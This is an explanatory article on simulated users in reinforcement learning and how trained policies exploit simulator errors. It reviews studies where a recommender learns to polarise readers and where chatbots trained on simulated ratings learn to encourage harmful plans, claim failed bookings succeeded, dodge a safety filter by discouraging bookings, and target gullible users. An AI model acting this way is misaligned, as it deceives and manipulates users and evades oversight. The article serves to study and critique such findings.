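# Adversarial probing of simulated users for responses no real person would give

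## What a simulated user is and how a policy can exploit its errors

A user simulator, or user model, is a program that stands in for a person. It receives what an AI system shows or says and returns something a person might do next, such as a click, a reply, a rating, a changed belief or another ten minutes of use. Engineers use simulators to train AI systems and to test them before real people see the result. Common settings include recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or products that a service displays, and dialogue systems, which book flights or handle complaints in conversation.

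Every simulator makes some errors. These might be tolerable in an ordinary forecast, but a system that learns from a simulator gets its rewards from the simulator's responses, including the mistaken ones. Suppose the system starts to pester its simulated users, and they use the product more. This may be a *manipulation finding*, which is evidence that a system learned to gain reward by changing or deceiving its users. It may also be a *simulator loophole*, an input that earns reward from the simulated users but would not from real people. Because the score looks the same in both cases, researchers use adversarial probing, a deliberate search for loopholes, to tell which of the two they have.

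### Why researchers simulate people

Many of these systems are trained with reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick its next action, such as which song to show or which question to ask. The *reward* is a number attached to the outcome, such as minutes of use or a completed booking. *Optimisation* means repeatedly adjusting the policy to increase the reward. The computer runs the current policy, records which actions came before high rewards, makes those actions more likely, and starts again. The procedure is the same whether a high reward came from a satisfied customer or from a bug.

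Learning like this takes many attempts, often more than real users would tolerate. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) gives this as its reason for building a simulator, and adds that simulated users let a system try conversations that aren't in any existing record.

Live tests also have drawbacks, even when they are small. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, describe the problem at YouTube Music, where new users pick artists they like when they sign up. Each person signs up only once, so a bad experimental version leaves no chance to recover. Detecting a small difference between versions also takes a large sample, and therefore time.

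Other uses have less to do with cost. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommender systems, mentions stress tests for safety and fairness, and the study of slow effects such as echo chambers. Some tasks also need a second person. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Jessy Lin and Nicholas Tomlin, 2025) gives the example of a tutor, which needs a student who can fail to understand its explanations in order to learn which ones work.

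### Three kinds of simulator

Traditional simulated users follow hand-written rules. In the usual design, which *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) calls agenda-based, the program keeps a stack of things the user has to state or find out, such as a destination or a price, and fixed rules decide what comes up next. Anyone can trace a response to its rule, but someone must know the domain well enough to write the rules.

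A second kind uses a statistical model fitted to logs of real behaviour instead of rules. Hsu and colleagues built theirs from records of people who had signed up for YouTube Music and then listened for some weeks. One neural network generates an imaginary person with a few background facts, such as location and device, and a list of artists the person would later play. For each artist shown on the sign-up screen, another network gives the probability that this person selects it and the probability that they carry on.

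The newest kind of simulated user is a language model. In a *role-playing simulator*, the engineer gives the model instructions such as "You want to exchange these shoes for a larger size. You are concise." In a *fine-tuned simulator*, the engineer trains the model further on what real users wrote. *MUSE* (2026) cites several studies that found instructions alone insufficient, because developers have already trained commercial models to be helpful assistants, which makes them behave unlike real customers.

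*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how closely simulated users resemble real people. In the study, 451 people worked through 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and 31 language models did the same tasks with the same agent. On a 0 to 100 scale of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 against one another and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. The simulated customers gave all their details up front and seldom pushed back. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was, with success rates of up to 77.8%, compared with 63.6% with people. Four models fine-tuned for human-like behaviour did not close the gap. The agent did worse with them than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models'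 trouble following complicated role-play instructions. The human participants were paid volunteers who were also playing roles, so their results don't exactly represent real customers either.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A simulator can be accurate on average and still be a poor thing to optimise against. Suppose an app can send any of several messages, each of which would actually keep a user for 50 minutes. The simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the app sends the message with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 58 minutes with 10 messages to choose from, 63 with 100, and 66 with 1,000. The true figure is still 50 and the simulator is no less accurate, but searching more messages tends to turn up larger overestimates.

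The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in systems that learn from a fixed set of records. The action with the highest estimated value can also be one that the records never show in that situation, so no data exist to correct the estimate. The learning method then carries the inflated value back into its estimates for earlier situations.

These errors are systematic, and a policy can learn to produce them at will. The classic example is Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), in which an agent practised a shooting game inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing a fireball. This trick does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed this to such policies usually ending up in states far from the training data, where the imitation is wrong.

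*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) lists sycophancy, here the habit of going along with the AI system's mistakes, among the artefacts that a policy can exploit to gain approval without solving the user's problem. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent learned customer-service tasks with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as its user. The agent was trained once at temperature 0.1, which kept the simulated user's wording almost fixed, and once at 1.0, which let it vary freely. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. But when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked around training step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek stayed high. The agent with the more varied user held steady or kept improving under GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook it.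 The curves show that the first agent had specialised in one simulator, but not whether it relied on a particular trick. They also don't show how either agent would perform with real people, since GPT-4.1 is a simulated user too.

Two studies of simulated robots suggest that ordinary accuracy checks can miss errors that a policy will exploit, though robots are only an analogy for people. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a learned scorer for a drawer task reached an accuracy of 0.88 on data held back from its training. Among the candidate actions the planner was choosing between, however, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, adjusted a published simulator of a walking robot in 18 different ways. All 18 versions predicted the robot's movement better than the original at one and at eight steps ahead,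 but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Accuracy checks cover the situations in the data, which may overlap little with the high-predicted-reward situations that optimisation leads to.

### Three grades of response: an invented example

The example that follows is also invented. An app's owner wants people to use it more and can choose how many notifications to send. The logs cover users who received between 0 and 5 notifications a day, and a straight line fits them well:

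minutes of use per day = 30 + 4 × (notifications per day)

For numbers of notifications that appear in the logs, this predicts between 30 and 50 minutes of use, which is sensible. But if the reward is the predicted minutes and a computer chooses the number of notifications, the best policy is to send as many as the software allows, because the prediction keeps rising in a straight line.

| Notifications a day | Predicted use | Grade |
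|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 minutes | within the logs |
| 20 | 110 minutes | unsupported |
| 200 | 830 minutes (13 h 50 min) | extreme |
| 400 | 1,630 minutes (27 h 10 min) | impossible |

An *impossible response* is one that no person could give. At 353 notifications, the line passes the 1,440 minutes in a day, and that limit alone is enough to show that the response is impossible.

An *extreme response* is one that only a few real people give. Nearly fourteen hours in one app is physically possible, and a few very heavy users come near it. Judging whether such a response is realistic therefore requires evidence about how long the heaviest users stay and whether notifications keep them there.

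An *unsupported response* looks ordinary and lies outside the data on which the model was built. Plenty of people use an app for 110 minutes a day, so a check on the output finds nothing wrong. The trouble is the input, since nobody in the logs ever received 20 notifications. Perhaps most people would mute the app at the tenth. (The predictions at 200 and 400 are unsupported too, but there a stronger objection comes first.)

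An unsupported prediction can still be accurate. Hsu and colleagues ran their simulator on a sign-up policy that had not produced its training data. It predicted that the new policy would change the number of artists selected by +1.36%, and the measured change after launch, over 500,000 real users, was +1.17%. They give two conditions for trusting such a forecast: the training data must be varied, and the new policy must not differ radically from the old ones. Going from 5 notifications to 20 clearly fails the second condition. *Goodhart in the Planner* reports a similar exception, a window-opening task where searching harder improved the true result even though most of the robot's states lay outside the labelled data.

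An error is exploitable when it reverses the ranking of two policies. Suppose a simulator predicts that people will use an app for 110 minutes if they get 20 notifications and 50 minutes if they get 5. Real people also use it for 50 minutes with 5 notifications, but with 20 they mute most of them and use it for 35 minutes. The simulator therefore ranks 20 notifications above 5, the reverse of the real order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation as this kind of reversal and proves that it is essentially unavoidable once the set of available policies is large. A simulator whose numbers were all 10% too high would reverse no rankings and would be safe to optimise against. So a researcher need not remove every error from a simulator, but should look for the ones that change which policy ranks highest.

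### Two directions of search

V(π, m) is the reward that policy π earns with user m. A researcher can hold the simulated user fixed and vary the policy to find the actions that maximize V. Ordinary training does this by accident, but doing it on purpose can find responses that no person would give. Wherever V is suspiciously high, the researcher can then ask whether the same policy would earn a similar reward with people. In the notification example, this search goes straight to the software's limit.

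The researcher can instead hold the policy fixed and vary the user, looking for the simulated person with the lowest V. An *adversarial user model* is a simulated user trained to make a given policy fail in this way. Suppose the app has settled on three notifications a day, and each user is described by two numbers, the base minutes and the minutes gained or lost per notification. A search can find a user with a base of 30 who loses 10 minutes per notification and stops using the app altogether. Such a person may or may not exist. An unrestricted search would go on to users who lose 1,000 minutes per notification, who certainly do not exist, so the policy's failure with them is no evidence against it.

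*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses a simpler method than a search. It weakens the simulated user by varying degrees and records how far each agent's success rate changes. On one benchmark, success rates fell less for agents that had trained with weak users, but these agents had started lower with the strong user and did no better than the others with the weak one. The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless the starting success rate is also reported.

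Searching over policies exposes faults in the simulator, while searching over simulated users exposes faults in the policy, provided those users are believable. Both searches depend on an outside standard of what people do.

### Two errors a filter can make

That standard is usually a *plausibility bound*, a limit based on physical facts or human data. The researcher rejects or flags any simulated response beyond it. Any such filter can keep a false manipulation finding by letting through a response that no real person would give, or discard a true one by rejecting a response that some real people do give.

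The notification example shows how hard it is to avoid both. A 24-hour bound excludes the 400-notification policy, but optimisation under that bound then produces a policy of 352 notifications with a predicted 1,438 minutes of use, which passes the filter because it is two minutes under the limit. Policies optimised against a bound tend to end up very close to it, so if the bound excludes only impossible predictions, the highest-scoring policy left can be the one with the most absurd prediction that is still possible.

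A 12-hour bound would also remove the 14-hour response. But if heavy notification really does drive one user in a thousand to 14 hours a day, the stricter filter removes the only users the policy seriously harms, and the policy's average effect on everyone else may look mild.

The same thing can happen with conversation. Excessive politeness is a well-measured fault of language models that play customers, but a rule that discarded polite turns as artificial would also discard 15.3% of what people wrote in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

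Which error is worse depends on the use. For an engineer who wants a policy that works on real people, keeping false responses is worse, because the policy will learn to rely on them. For an auditor who wants to know whether a system could harm anyone, discarding true responses is worse. Tightening or loosening the bound reduces one error but increases the other. Better evidence about how real people respond can reduce both, but this evidence is scarcest for extreme responses because few people give them.

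## Two findings of manipulation that rest on simulated users

A filter's two errors matter most when a finding of manipulation rests entirely on simulated users. Two studies have such findings, one of a recommender for political articles and one of chatbots that train on user ratings. In each, the designers wrote some of the behaviour into the simulated users and the policy learned the rest, so a reader has to separate the two to know what the study found.

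### A recommender that polarises its readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first version 2021) simulates a service that recommends 30 political articles, one after another, to a single reader. Each article comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The reader is modeled as three probabilities of clicking, one for each source. A "strong left" reader starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. The policy earns one point per click, and its only inputs are how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the reader clicked on.

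A single rule changes the reader. When a left-wing reader gets a right-wing article, the simulator raises the chance of a click on left-wing articles:

new chance = the smaller of p × old chance and 0.75

Here p is a random "polarisation factor" that averages more than 1. Right-wing readers who get left-wing articles change in the mirror-image way, and centrists don't change at all. Once raised, a number never falls. The idea comes from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans added the limit of 0.75 themselves because they thought it unrealistic that anyone would click on every congenial article, and they call the figure arbitrary.

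Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the policy with Q-learning, using a table that estimates, for every possible combination of counts, how many clicks will follow each of the three recommendations. The program corrects the estimate after every article. Industrial systems usually replace the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the table because this method provably approaches the best possible policy, whereas a network might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering earned more clicks. Each run of 30 articles used one of five simulated readers, chosen at random: strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right or strong right.

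For left-wing readers, the trained policy recommends centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of the run, and the clicks reveal which way the reader leans. In the second quarter it mostly recommends right-wing articles, which these readers seldom click on. It returns to left-wing articles for the second half, when the readers click on them more often than they did at the start. The policy does the reverse with right-wing readers, and it mostly shows centrists what they liked to begin with.

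An example shows how right-wing articles can increase the total number of clicks from a left-wing reader. Suppose p is always 1.1 (an invented value) and the policy has already inferred that the reader is strongly left-wing. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles would bring only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the reader's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75, and the remaining 23 articles would then bring 17.25. The total is about 18 clicks, 50% more than from left-wing articles alone. This is the best plan available, and it pushes the reader to the limit that the designers had picked by intuition.

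The designers supplied the effect, its direction and its permanence. From click counts alone, the policy learned when to use the effect and which users it works on. But Kasirzadeh and Evans had deliberately chosen a learner that finds whatever increases its reward. Sending a strong left reader one right-wing article at the start is worthwhile once p exceeds about 1.03, so the experiment could hardly have come out differently.

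In the simulation, the effect of an article on a reader never wears off, and readers never leave. If, with p at 1.1, the effect of a right-wing article wore off after the next seven recommendations, sending one would lose 0.3 clicks and regain only 0.28. If 7% of readers closed the app at each unwelcome article, the policy would do best never to send one. The rule also takes effect after a single article, although Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the research behind it as being about high volumes of opposing content. And it changes clicks, which the study uses as a proxy for opinions. If real readers recover or leave, the three-phase strategy exploits a flaw in the simulator, even though a partisan who clicks on three in four congenial articles would look normal.

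### What the unseen readers test

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran the trained policy on four simulated readers that were not used in training. One leaned further left than any of the original five, one leaned further right, and two had little interest in the centre. Kasirzadeh and Evans saw the same three phases and take this as a sign that the tampering is robust.

The new readers differ from the old ones only in their starting numbers, which the same hand-written rule then changes. The test therefore shows that the policy had not memorised five individuals, a modest result for a policy that looks up click counts in a table. An extreme left reader produces much the same counts as a strong left one, so the policy looks up the same entries. The test can't show what would happen with readers who respond differently to the same articles. A test of that should keep the starting numbers and change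 the rule, so that some readers drift towards what they read, some get bored and some quit. The weakness of the customer-service agent in *LOGIGEN* likewise appeared only with a different simulated user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a policy *exploits* user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations don't change preferences. A sharper check would therefore be to switch off the polarisation rule, train again and compare the two policies. They instead compare their policy with two simple recommenders. One always recommends at random. The other recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to whichever source has done best, and it earned about as many clicks as the tampering policy. They find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on tampering although a comparable alternative existed.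 But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, and each of those also triggers the rule. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks the best policy would earn without any polarising effect.

They also make a formal argument that needs no simulation. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which others. In their diagram, a path runs from a recommendation to the reader's hidden preferences, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. They call tampering "learnable" if the policy can raise its reward along that path, but they note that a given system won't necessarily learn it. That depends on how large the effect is and how long it lasts, which the diagram doesn't show.

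Kasirzadeh and Evans concede most of this. They describe their simulation as highly abstract and say it demonstrates a possibility more than it shows how tampering would look in a real service. Among other things, they ask for longer runs, readers whose interests also change for outside reasons, and effects closer to those measured in people. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that builds on the study, Sparr (2022) says their model learns to tamper when the polarisation mechanism is present. Sparr used a different account of opinion, in which people can move towards what they read as well as away from it. However, Sparr gave agents rewards designed to encourage manipulation, and therefore tested whether a designer could shift opinions on purpose, not whether a policy rewarded only for clicks would end up doing so.

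### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what would happen if a company trained its chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers simulated the users with language models instead of a hand-written rule. In most experiments, the chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training.

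Each round of training starts with opening situations drawn from about 128,000 that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance, enough that none has to be used twice. The chatbot replies, and another language model plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. The researchers then label the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-scoring sixteenth "thumbs down", which at their usual settings means ten of each out of 160. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from separate good and bad examples, makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The next round uses the updated chatbot, and training continues until the ratings stop rising.

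There were four settings. In the table, the third column comes from the designers and the fourth from the training.

| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A patient feels tempted by drink, gambling, theft or the like | Approval of the harmful plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this | Not hearing about errors | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan or carry on as if nothing had happened |
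| Action advice | The user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | Replies that fit a good mood, after a step that always turns out to feel good | To leave out the risks, so that more users take the step |
| Political questions | The user asks a question with a partisan slant | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also did the rating, except in action advice, where the team found it too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Therapy talk and political questions last one reply, but booking assistance and action advice last two, so there the simulator also has to produce the user's next state. Llama writes the user's next message, and a "transition model" estimates whether the user will break off. In action advice, GPT-4o-mini instead rates how likely the user is to take the risky step on a scale of 1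 to 5. The simulator turns this score into a probability, randomly draws the outcome and passes the decision to the simulated user.

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in action advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on. GPT-4o-mini scored the conversations, and the team counted one as harmful if it scored above the midpoint of the relevant scale, except in action advice, where they counted how often the user took the risky step. For the most harmful therapy topics, the rate of harmful conversations with exploitable users reached 100%. Three versions of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under the same training.

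### When only 2% of users are exploitable

All of these results assume that every user rewards harmful replies, which is hardly credible for therapy. In the therapy conversations, the team split the users into "gameable" ones, from whom a chatbot can get a good rating by harmful means, and the rest. When the topic was overspending, the rating prompt stated that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and that any other user would like the opposite. Claude also wrote background notes, which the chatbot received as its memory of the user. These notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

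Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately. The team illustrated this with two nearly identical patients, both cooks who had shouted at a colleague and then at a spouse. The trained chatbot offered to help the "independent" cook find the causes of his anger, but told the "gullible" one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

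The designers had decided that both groups exist, that they want opposite things and that they can be told apart by the notes. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a listener asked how to determine who is gameable, and Carroll answered that the team had set this itself through the character traits. The chatbot itself found the connection between the notes and the ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added that the result "is to be expected", since only a chatbot that treats the groups differently can earn the highest reward. They also wrote that the incentive depends in part on how easy gameable users are to recognise.

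The team tested this dependence, with gameable users making up half of the population. In one version, the notes contained no hint of gullibility, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target the gullible. The team suggests that describing users as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, the two groups had identical openings, and the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

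These rates would not carry over to the 2% condition. Among 1,000 users they would mean harmful replies to 15 of the 20 gameable users and to 196 of the 980 others, and those 196 would give bad ratings. More generally, if a chatbot can't tell the groups apart, a harmful reply raises the average rating only when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

where q is the gameable share, G is the rating gained with a gameable user and L is the rating lost with anyone else. At 50%, G merely has to exceed L. At 2%, G has to be more than 49 times L, and since ratings run from 1 to 10, L would have to be under 0.2 points. Williams and colleagues make the same point in words, that the harmful share would probably change with the mix of users. The 2% finding therefore holds where something gives the gameable users away. Whether real chat histories do so as plainly as Claude's notes is a question that only data from real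 people can answer.

### Attempts to train the harm away

The team tried two remedies. Mixing conventional safety examples into every round had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and remove the harmful ones. The team tested this with a plain prompt, a long list of principles and a five-point scale, and a fourth variant used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly the best.

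In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, and the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass and was a little worried about subtitles. Instead of reporting that the booking tool had failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter missed this kind of reply even though its prompt included the fact that users can't see the tool fail.

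Standard safety tests also missed much of the harm. One measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. The ICLR version reports a rate of 0.12 for the original chatbot, 0.18 after therapy training with only gameable users, and 0.10 after training in the 2% condition. Adding safety examples to the therapy training lowered the rate to 0.04, but the chatbot still encouraged gameable patients, which an auditor who tested it only on typical users would have missed.

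### Where a loophole could be hiding

Much of what the simulated users reward is assumed in the prompts, which anyone can read. The rating prompts for therapy talk and action advice include a line that the user hates responses that refuse to engage, which penalises what a safety-trained chatbot tends to do. In booking assistance, the chatbot's instructions include the point that a user who isn't told about an error won't know about it. These choices make harmful replies more likely, and a critic can dispute them without running any experiments.

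The training setup may also contain several loopholes that its designers did not intend. When a user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary for political change, the trained chatbot praised Stalin and called deaths the price of greatness. The rating model is instructed to prefer agreement, so it may keep giving higher scores to stronger agreement even where most real sympathisers would recoil. Similarly, the festival-goer asked for a ticket and got remarks about subtitles, which might well annoy a real person. In three of the four settings, the chatbot and its rater also started out as the same model, and the rater may favour wording that resembles its own. The feedback is also unusually clean, because every conversation gets a decimal score, whereas a company would have only occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

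Some of the team's results suggest that the manipulation does not come from a quirk of one simulator. Two different models supplied the simulated users' ratings, and a cruder training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. A chatbot trained on action advice, with GPT-4o-mini as its rater, also lied consistently when the team moved it to booking assistance, where Llama was the rater. None of these checks compares the simulated ratings with human ones.

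Williams and colleagues admit that a booking tool that always fails and risky steps that always feel good are unrealistic. They say they set out to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. Their main defence is that the simulated users only have to resemble a small minority of real ones, because training will find that minority. This is a fair reply to the objection that most people would never reward such answers, but it holds only if some people would reward them and the chatbot can recognise those people. As evidence that such people exist, the authors mention press reports of chatbots that encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm. Some of these chatbots ran on platforms known to train on user feedback, but the authors claim only that such training could have been the cause.

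They ran no experiment with real users, which they say would have been costly and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. They cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers to factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism with real people, at lower stakes, but doesn't test these simulated users. The ethical objection is strong for addiction and violence but much weaker for bookings. Volunteers could safely rate the festival conversation before and after learning that the booking had failed, and their ratings would show whether the manipulation works on people or only on Llama.

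## Penalties and ensembles that keep a policy near the data

The political recommender and the chatbots could reach situations where their simulated users' responses were guesswork. An engineer who plans to release a policy to real customers has to prevent this. One remedy is to leave the simulator's errors in place but lower the reward wherever a prediction is based on little data, so that the policy gains less from those situations.

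### A limit on unusual actions

In an early case, Alibaba wanted a better policy for ranking search results on Taobao, its Chinese shopping site, without training one on live customers. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulated shoppers used instead.

The team first ran a random ranking policy on part of the site's live traffic and recorded about 400 million interactions. They trained one neural network to generate customers, each with a search request. Standard training mostly produced the most common kinds of customer, so they added two terms to the network's objective, one for variety and one for a realistic mix of customer types. A second network learned whether a customer shown a page of goods buys, turns the page or leaves. Its reward came from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The team trained this second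 network alongside an imitation of the ranking engine so that the simulated customers could handle more than one way of ranking.

The simulator looked faithful. Among a million generated customers, the proportions of shopper types and the purchase rates of each type were close to the real ones. The simulator also reproduced the rise and fall of purchases over the day, although that check used the same random ranking policy that had produced the logs.

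When the team used TRPO, a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a new ranking policy on the simulator, TRPO easily produced policies that did well with simulated customers and poorly with real ones. The simulator was most accurate for policies close to the one that generated the logs, but such policies offer little improvement. Shi and colleagues don't say which simulated responses the overfitted policies exploited.

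Their remedy starts from the observation that most actions in the logs were small. An action here is a list of numbers that determines the ranking, and its norm, ||a||, is its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of the squares). The *action norm constraint* reduces the reward for unusually long actions:

r' = r / (1 + ρ × max(||a|| − μ, 0))

The original reward r is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. There is no penalty while the action's norm is at most μ, and ρ sets how steeply the penalty grows above that. The team used μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1. If an action consists of two numbers, (0.006, 0.008) has a norm of 0.01 and keeps its full reward. The action (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5, so a purchase earns only 1/1.49, or about 0.67. If unpenalized actions lead to a purchase on 10% of simulated pages, this larger one has to do so on 14.9% to earn the same average reward.

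The constraint limits what the policy does, whereas a plausibility bound limits how the simulated customer responds. The constraint is also crude because it ignores direction. It allows small actions of a kind that never occurs in the logs and rules out large actions that real customers would like.

On the real site, the constrained policy sold more than the unconstrained one, in both number and value of goods, though Shi and colleagues show this only in a chart, without numbers. They also compared the policy trained in the simulator with two that learned directly from the logs, mainly by imitating rankings that had preceded purchases. With the simulator-trained policy, 10.1% of pages led to a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two. A policy that had merely exploited the simulator would probably not have beaten them, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the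 gain came from the constraint.

The invented notification example shows how much the choice of ρ matters. Suppose μ is 5, the largest number of notifications in the logs. For n notifications above 5, the adjusted reward is (30 + 4n) / (1 + ρ(n − 5)). If ρ is greater than 0.08, this falls as n rises above 5, and the best policy sends five. If ρ is less than 0.08, it keeps rising, and the best policy sends as many as the software allows, as it did without the constraint. No value of ρ produces a cautious trial of six or seven. The simulator can't show which ρ is right, whereas Shi and colleagues could at least test theirs on live customers.

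### Penalties for uncertain predictions

The norm of an action is only a rough guide to how far a prediction lies from the data. A more general method, called MOPO, estimates how unreliable each prediction is and subtracts a penalty:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × p

Here p is the estimated unreliability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to recommender systems and restates its guarantee. Suppose the penalty on every policy is at least as large as the simulator's error about that policy. Then the true reward of the policy with the best adjusted reward can fall below that of any other policy by at most twice the other policy's penalty. The bound is twice the penalty because the adjustment subtracts the penalty once, and the simulator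 may also have underestimated the other policy's reward by up to the same amount.

In the notification example, the simulator predicts 110 minutes of use at 20 notifications a day, but true use is 35 minutes. The penalty must therefore be at least 75 minutes, which lowers the adjusted prediction to 35 or less. Five notifications a day then score higher, at 49 minutes after a penalty of perhaps 1 minute. The guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the simulator's error, which nobody can measure for a policy that no real person has experienced.

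The engineer can estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of user models built separately, for instance from different random starting points. The models should agree where data are plentiful and are more likely to differ elsewhere. If three models predict that a user will watch 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of a video, the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.08. If they predict 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 for another video, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the average, with λ = 1, gives adjusted rewards of 0.52 and 0.27, so the policy prefers the first video.

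Gao and colleagues train an ensemble in which each member predicts a user's response and a variance, which estimates how far off the prediction may be. They describe the penalty as covering both the members' uncertainty and the randomness of users, but their formula takes the largest variance any member predicts and leaves out the spread between members. If two members predicted 20% and 90% for the same video, each with a small variance, the penalty would be small.

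### Caution and popular videos

To test policies, Gao and colleagues used data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. In one dataset, KuaiRec, 1,411 people had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. The data contain the real viewing time for whatever a policy recommends to one of them, so this part of the test needs no simulated response.

The exception is quitting, which follows a rule the team wrote. A session ends as soon as the policy repeats a category within four videos, and otherwise after 30 videos. To support the rule, they analysed the logs of 27,285 video viewers and 120,322 music listeners. In nearly every group of similarly active people, those who got more repetition were less likely to come back the next day. This supports a rule that penalises repetition, but not one this severe, because the analysis gives no evidence that a single repeat drives people away.

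The table below gives the results on KuaiRec, averaged over training. The last column is the share of recommendations from the most popular categories, which together cover 80% of the items in the training data.

| Method | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Popular categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.770 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36.2% |
| Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | 0.892 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 47.9% |
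| Uncertainty penalty and variety term (DORL) | 0.767 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 37.9% |

The uncertainty penalty improved the choice of individual videos. But popular categories have the most data and therefore the smallest penalties, so the policy recommended them more often, repeated itself and lost its users sooner. Gao and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. The penalty makes one of a filter's two errors, discarding true responses. Some users like obscure videos, but predictions for those videos look unreliable because few people have watched them.

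Their own method, DORL, adds a term for variety:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × variety

Suppose a user has just watched videos 3, 7 and 8. The program finds every place in the logs where someone watched these three in a row, in any order, and counts which videos came next. The entropy of those counts is lowest if the old recommender always followed with the same video, and high if it followed with many different ones. The term doesn't depend on which video the policy recommends now, so it works indirectly, by rewarding the policy for steering users into situations where the logs contain reactions to many different videos. Hsu and colleagues had a more direct remedy at YouTube Music, where they could collect logs from several policies.

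DORL nearly doubled the total reward on KuaiRec and raised it from 10.9 to 11.9 on KuaiRand, a second Kuaishou dataset. Its reward per video is no better than with no penalty, and its share of popular categories is slightly higher. The whole improvement comes from longer sessions, and the hand-written quitting rule determines how long a session lasts. When Gao and colleagues made the simulated users more tolerant by shortening the window to one video, other methods could beat DORL.

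### Neighbours in place of an ensemble

In *ROLeR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out a more basic weakness of ensembles. The same models produce both the reward prediction and the uncertainty estimate, so if those models are inaccurate, the estimate is less reliable too. On KuaiRec, they found that DORL's user model made large errors at every level of reward.

Their alternative uses the logs directly. For each user, the program finds the most similar users in the training data, judging by their features or viewing history, and averages their responses to the video in question. The average distance to these neighbours serves as the penalty:

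adjusted reward = neighbours' average × (1 − average distance) + λ × variety

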